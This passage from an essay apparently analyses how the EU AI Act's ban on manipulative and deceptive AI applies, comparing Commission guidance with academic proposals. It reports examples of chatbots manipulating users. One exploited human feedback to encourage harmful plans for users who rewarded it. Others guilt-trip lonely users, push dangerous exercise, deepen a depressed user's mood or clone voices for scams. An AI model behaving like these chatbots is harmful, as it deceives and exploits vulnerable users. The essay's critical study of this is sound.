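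The word "purposefully" seems to bring back the problem of intention. The Commission includes techniques that "objectively aim" to influence people in ways that undermine their free choice, and it accepts that a system can learn these without any human wanting it to. A system might learn them from training data that contains a lot of manipulation, and the Commission cites Carroll and colleagues' 2023 survey on this point. It might also learn to exploit the human feedback used in training, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did when it encouraged harmful plans because some simulated users rewarded it for doing so.

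The Commission doesn't count manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm that was reasonably likely. So in practice, a company's carelessness may matter more than its purpose. This resembles Marcia Baron's view that a reckless person can manipulate without intending to.

Recital 29, one of the explanatory notes that precede the Act's articles, extends the ban to people who know about an influence but can't control or resist it. A companion chatbot that reproached a lonely user whenever he tried to log off might meet this condition. The guilt-tripped friend would be a weaker case, even if the sulking had come from a chatbot, because she could have stayed at home.

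Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, with the aim or effect of deceiving people. One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. A language model's accidental falsehoods may not count if the provider has warned users, added safeguards, and kept the system out of settings such as health and elections, where mistakes can do serious harm.

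### A decision people would not otherwise have taken

The technique must also "appreciably" impair people's ability to make an informed decision. According to the European Commission, an informed decision requires understanding the options, their risks and benefits, and how the AI system might affect one's behaviour. Few people who use a chatbot could say how it might affect theirs, so the word "appreciably" is important. The Commission takes it to mean a substantial loss of the ability to decide.

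The distortion can be the system's objective or just its effect. In one of the Commission's examples, a company offers a chatbot to help people live healthily, but the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and encourages them to exercise excessively without rest or water. Some of them could be expected to follow the advice and have a heart attack. If the company took no suitable precautions, the ban applies even though it didn't intend this result.

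The Commission interprets "material distortion" using the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. The directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that can cause consumers to make a transactional decision, such as a purchase, that they would not otherwise have made. An authority only has to show that the practice is likely to affect the decision of an *average consumer*, a person who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It doesn't have to prove that anyone behaved differently.

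The average consumer test in EU law isn't statistical, so nobody has to show that a certain percentage of customers were misled. Courts and authorities judge how a typical consumer would react, and the Commission advises them to use behavioural research. The EU's Court of Justice clarified in 2024 that biases in thinking may impair even an average consumer's decisions. It has also held that accurate information can mislead if a trader presents it in a way that distorts the consumer's decision.

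Sunstein's *Manipulation* (2025) describes a hotel that advertises rooms for "just $200 a night" without mentioning another $90 in compulsory fees. A wealthy guest might have booked at $290 anyway. That wouldn't excuse the hotel under the directive, because the authority considers how the advertisement is likely to affect a typical reader.

The same approach reduces the problem of the manager who would have shredded the recall notice if the seller hadn't hidden it. What the manager would have done doesn't affect whether hiding a recall is likely to change a typical buyer's decision. The seller's lawyer could still argue about causation, but the authority wouldn't have to work out how this particular buyer would have learned of the recall.

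Testing a system's effect on the average user can miss the people most at risk. Williams and colleagues' chatbot gave harmful advice to the 2 per cent of users who rewarded it and proper advice to everyone else, so a test on a typical user would have found nothing wrong. The Commission wants authorities to start with the average member of the group that a system targets, but lets them assess the effect on specific individuals instead when manipulation is highly personalised or affects particularly vulnerable people.

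Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit people's weaknesses due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if they distort behaviour in a significantly harmful way. Authorities don't have to show that the system impaired an informed decision, because these people are legally presumed to be less able to make one. Loneliness isn't on the list, since anyone may be lonely, but the Commission says exploiting it may still fall under the general ban.

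### Manipulation that remains legal

The AI Act still allows many manipulative systems because they aren't likely to cause *significant* harm. The harm can be physical, psychological or financial, and the European Commission considers how severe it is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, and how many people it affects. Bruises, for example, usually don't count as significant harm. The consumer directive has no such threshold, so a trader who misleads people out of small sums could break the directive without breaking the Act. But the Act also protects people outside commercial settings.

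The Act treats manipulation and harm as separate conditions. Sunstein likewise defines manipulation before judging it. He doubts that a single definition could cover all cases, and he offers two quite different accounts. He intends his preferred definitions in the first chapter to capture only an important set of cases. A legislature can also limit its definition in this way, as long as the cases it wants to ban are clearly included.

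The Commission doesn't always separate whether influence is manipulative from whether it harms the target. It says that manipulation often benefits the manipulator at the target's expense, while lawful persuasion aligns the interests of both parties. But honest persuasion doesn't have to serve the interests of the person persuaded. For example, a charity can use accurate figures, without pressure, to persuade someone to give money purely for the benefit of strangers. The Commission's other criteria seem more useful: whether the system is open about its objectives, gives people accurate information and lets them evaluate it.

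Consent also matters. The Commission describes a program that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language faster. It doesn't consider the program manipulative if it operates openly and people freely choose to use it. By the same standard, the aspiring runner's coach wouldn't be manipulative either.

A therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking is also outside the ban, but for another reason. Quitting may cause some discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers this temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. This argument depends on the result, and the Commission doesn't mention whether the users agreed to the subliminal messages. If they didn't, many people would say the chatbot manipulated them for their own good, much as the nurse did when she flirted with the heart patient. The Act would permit this, though other laws might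 not.

The conditions are stricter for medical treatment. The Commission accepts subliminal techniques to treat a mental illness if the treatment complies with the law and medical standards, including the requirement for explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative. An AI version of the dog-phobia therapy would easily meet these conditions. Franklin and colleagues were wary of a similar exemption in an earlier draft because they thought Europe's medicines regulator didn't oversee digital therapies.

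### Changing preferences now and behaviour later

Franklin and colleagues had a broader objection to that draft, which the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. Its ban, like the one in the final version, concerned distorted *behaviour*. They argued that a system could change someone's preferences without immediately affecting what she does, and that the new preferences could lead to harmful behaviour much later. For example, a feed might spend two years making betting look glamorous to a teenager who has no money, and he might lose his savings at twenty-five. An authority that looked only at what he did while using the feed would find no distorted behaviour.

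They also argued that behaviour and preferences influence each other. A recommender learns what someone likes from her behaviour and changes what it shows her, which changes her behaviour and then her preferences. They therefore wanted the Act to ban systems that "purposefully and materially" manipulate or distort preferences.

The European Commission has partly answered this objection. It considers effects on how people form opinions and beliefs, and says the ban applies regardless of when the harm occurs, as long as the harm is reasonably likely. The teenager's case could fall under the ban if the company used a manipulative technique and could have foreseen his losses. But this would be hard to prove many years later, when friends, advertisements and other apps had also influenced him.

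The steered viewer is still unprotected, because her new taste for football does her no significant harm at any time. Franklin and colleagues' addition might protect her, but they define a preference as any mental process, conscious or not, that produces liking or disliking. Nearly every film and advertisement affects preferences in this sense, so the scope of their addition depends on what "distort" means. If it meant any material change, the proposal would have the same faults as the starting-state definition, and if it meant a change that wouldn't otherwise have happened, the proposal would cover the coach.

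They avoid some of this by restricting which techniques count. Drawing on Carroll and colleagues' survey, they look for a system that has an incentive to change people, acts as if it intends to, and does so covertly. A mathematics program that is open about what it teaches would not count as manipulative. They admit that guilt trips are a problem for any test of covertness. Their definition of an informed decision is also partly circular, because one of its four requirements is that nobody has manipulated the person. An authority couldn't use that requirement to find out whether manipulation had occurred.

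Some large-scale influence involves no obvious decision. Sunstein recounts that in 2012, Facebook's data scientists altered the feeds of 689,003 users for a week to see whether this would affect their emotions. People who saw fewer positive posts wrote fewer positive posts, and those who saw fewer negative posts wrote fewer negative ones. The experiment alarmed many people because it showed that a platform could deliberately make its users sadder or happier.

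If a company did this with an AI system today, an authority would have trouble finding significant harm, or any distorted decisions other than those about what to post. The Commission considers how many people are affected, but says that the effect on individuals must always be material and significant. Slightly lowering the moods of hundreds of thousands of people would therefore probably not be enough.

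Krook worries about the opposite pattern, in which many conversations with small effects add up to a large effect on one person. A chatbot that reflects a depressed user's mood back at him might reinforce it over months, though no single conversation seems to matter. Krook accepts that the Act covers cumulative harm but doubts it will prevent this kind. Comparing the user with his earlier self might show little change, because the chatbot may mainly have kept him from recovering. The counterfactual baseline suits this case better but is harder to apply. The Commission also excludes harm from outside causes that a company couldn't reasonably foresee or control, so a company could attribute the harm to other troubles in his life.

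Telling users they are talking to a machine may not help much. Krook argues that people can form emotional attachments to a chatbot despite such notices, and says there is growing evidence that labels can deepen their trust in it.

### The amendments of 2026

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act. *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes two additions to Article 5 that take effect on 2 December 2026. One concerns AI systems that produce realistic intimate images or recordings of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. The new provisions also use the word "manipulate", but there it refers to altering pictures and recordings, not influencing people's minds.

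The Digital Omnibus amendments seem to have left the EU AI Act's ban on manipulation unchanged. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an unofficial guide, the amendments rolled back nothing already in force. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still lists manipulative and deceptive techniques among the practices the Act prohibits.

### What developers can measure

Under the Act, the European Commission expects companies providing general-purpose chatbots to build in safeguards, test for foreseeable harm, tell users about the system's limits and forbid banned uses in their contracts with business customers. To do this, a company needs a way to recognise manipulation, and researchers at two developers have published definitions they could use to measure it.

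Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both techniques and changes in opinion, which roughly correspond to the Act's second and third conditions. A greater number of manipulative cues didn't change significantly more people's opinions on public policy, so an authority that found many appeals to fear in a chatbot's replies couldn't assume that they had caused its users' decisions.

The choice of comparison also matters. The control group read one-sided cards, but an authority might want to know what people would have decided after reading balanced information or nothing at all.

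Sharma and colleagues applied a standard of *disempowerment* to conversations with Anthropic's Claude. The standard compares users' beliefs with the truth, and their value judgements and actions with their own values. It does not require a comparison with an earlier or alternative state.

The table compares these standards. In it, the dishonest car seller uses a sales chatbot to conceal the recall and an AI system chooses the viewer's feed, so that both test cases fall within the AI Act.

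| Standard | Reference point | Process condition | Harm condition | Uninformed buyer | Steered viewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | The decision people would otherwise have taken | A subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique that impairs an informed decision | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Probably covered | Not covered |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | The decision an average consumer would otherwise have made | An unfair, misleading or aggressive practice | No threshold of significant harm | Covered | Unclear |
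| Franklin and colleagues' proposed addition | Undistorted preferences, which they don't specify | The system purposefully manipulates or distorts preferences | Not specified | Not covered, because her preferences stay the same | Covered if the feed's influence is purposeful |
| Akbulut and colleagues' evaluation | For opinions, a group that read one-sided cards | Manipulative cues in the model's replies | None needed to count a cue | Depends on what the control group knows | Unclear |
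| Sharma and colleagues' standard | The truth and the person's own values | None | None beyond the disempowerment itself | Covered, because her belief is false | Depends on her values |

Under the AI Act, the buyer's case depends on whether concealing something is a deceptive technique. The Commission describes deception as *presenting* false or misleading information, so complete silence might not qualify. But it also lists misdirection, which means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another, as a subliminal technique. A chatbot that talked about fuel economy whenever the buyer asked about safety could qualify as using either a deceptive or a subliminal technique. The harm condition is easier to satisfy if the fault is dangerous, because the buyer need not have had an accident. Akbulut and colleagues' opinion ratings would show the effect on her only if the control group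 had heard about the recall.

The viewer's feed might meet the condition about techniques, since she doesn't know how it influences her. The Act still wouldn't protect her, because a taste for football isn't a significant harm. If the feed had kept her awake night after night until she became ill, an authority could have a case against the company, but it would concern her lost sleep and her health rather than the change in what she likes.
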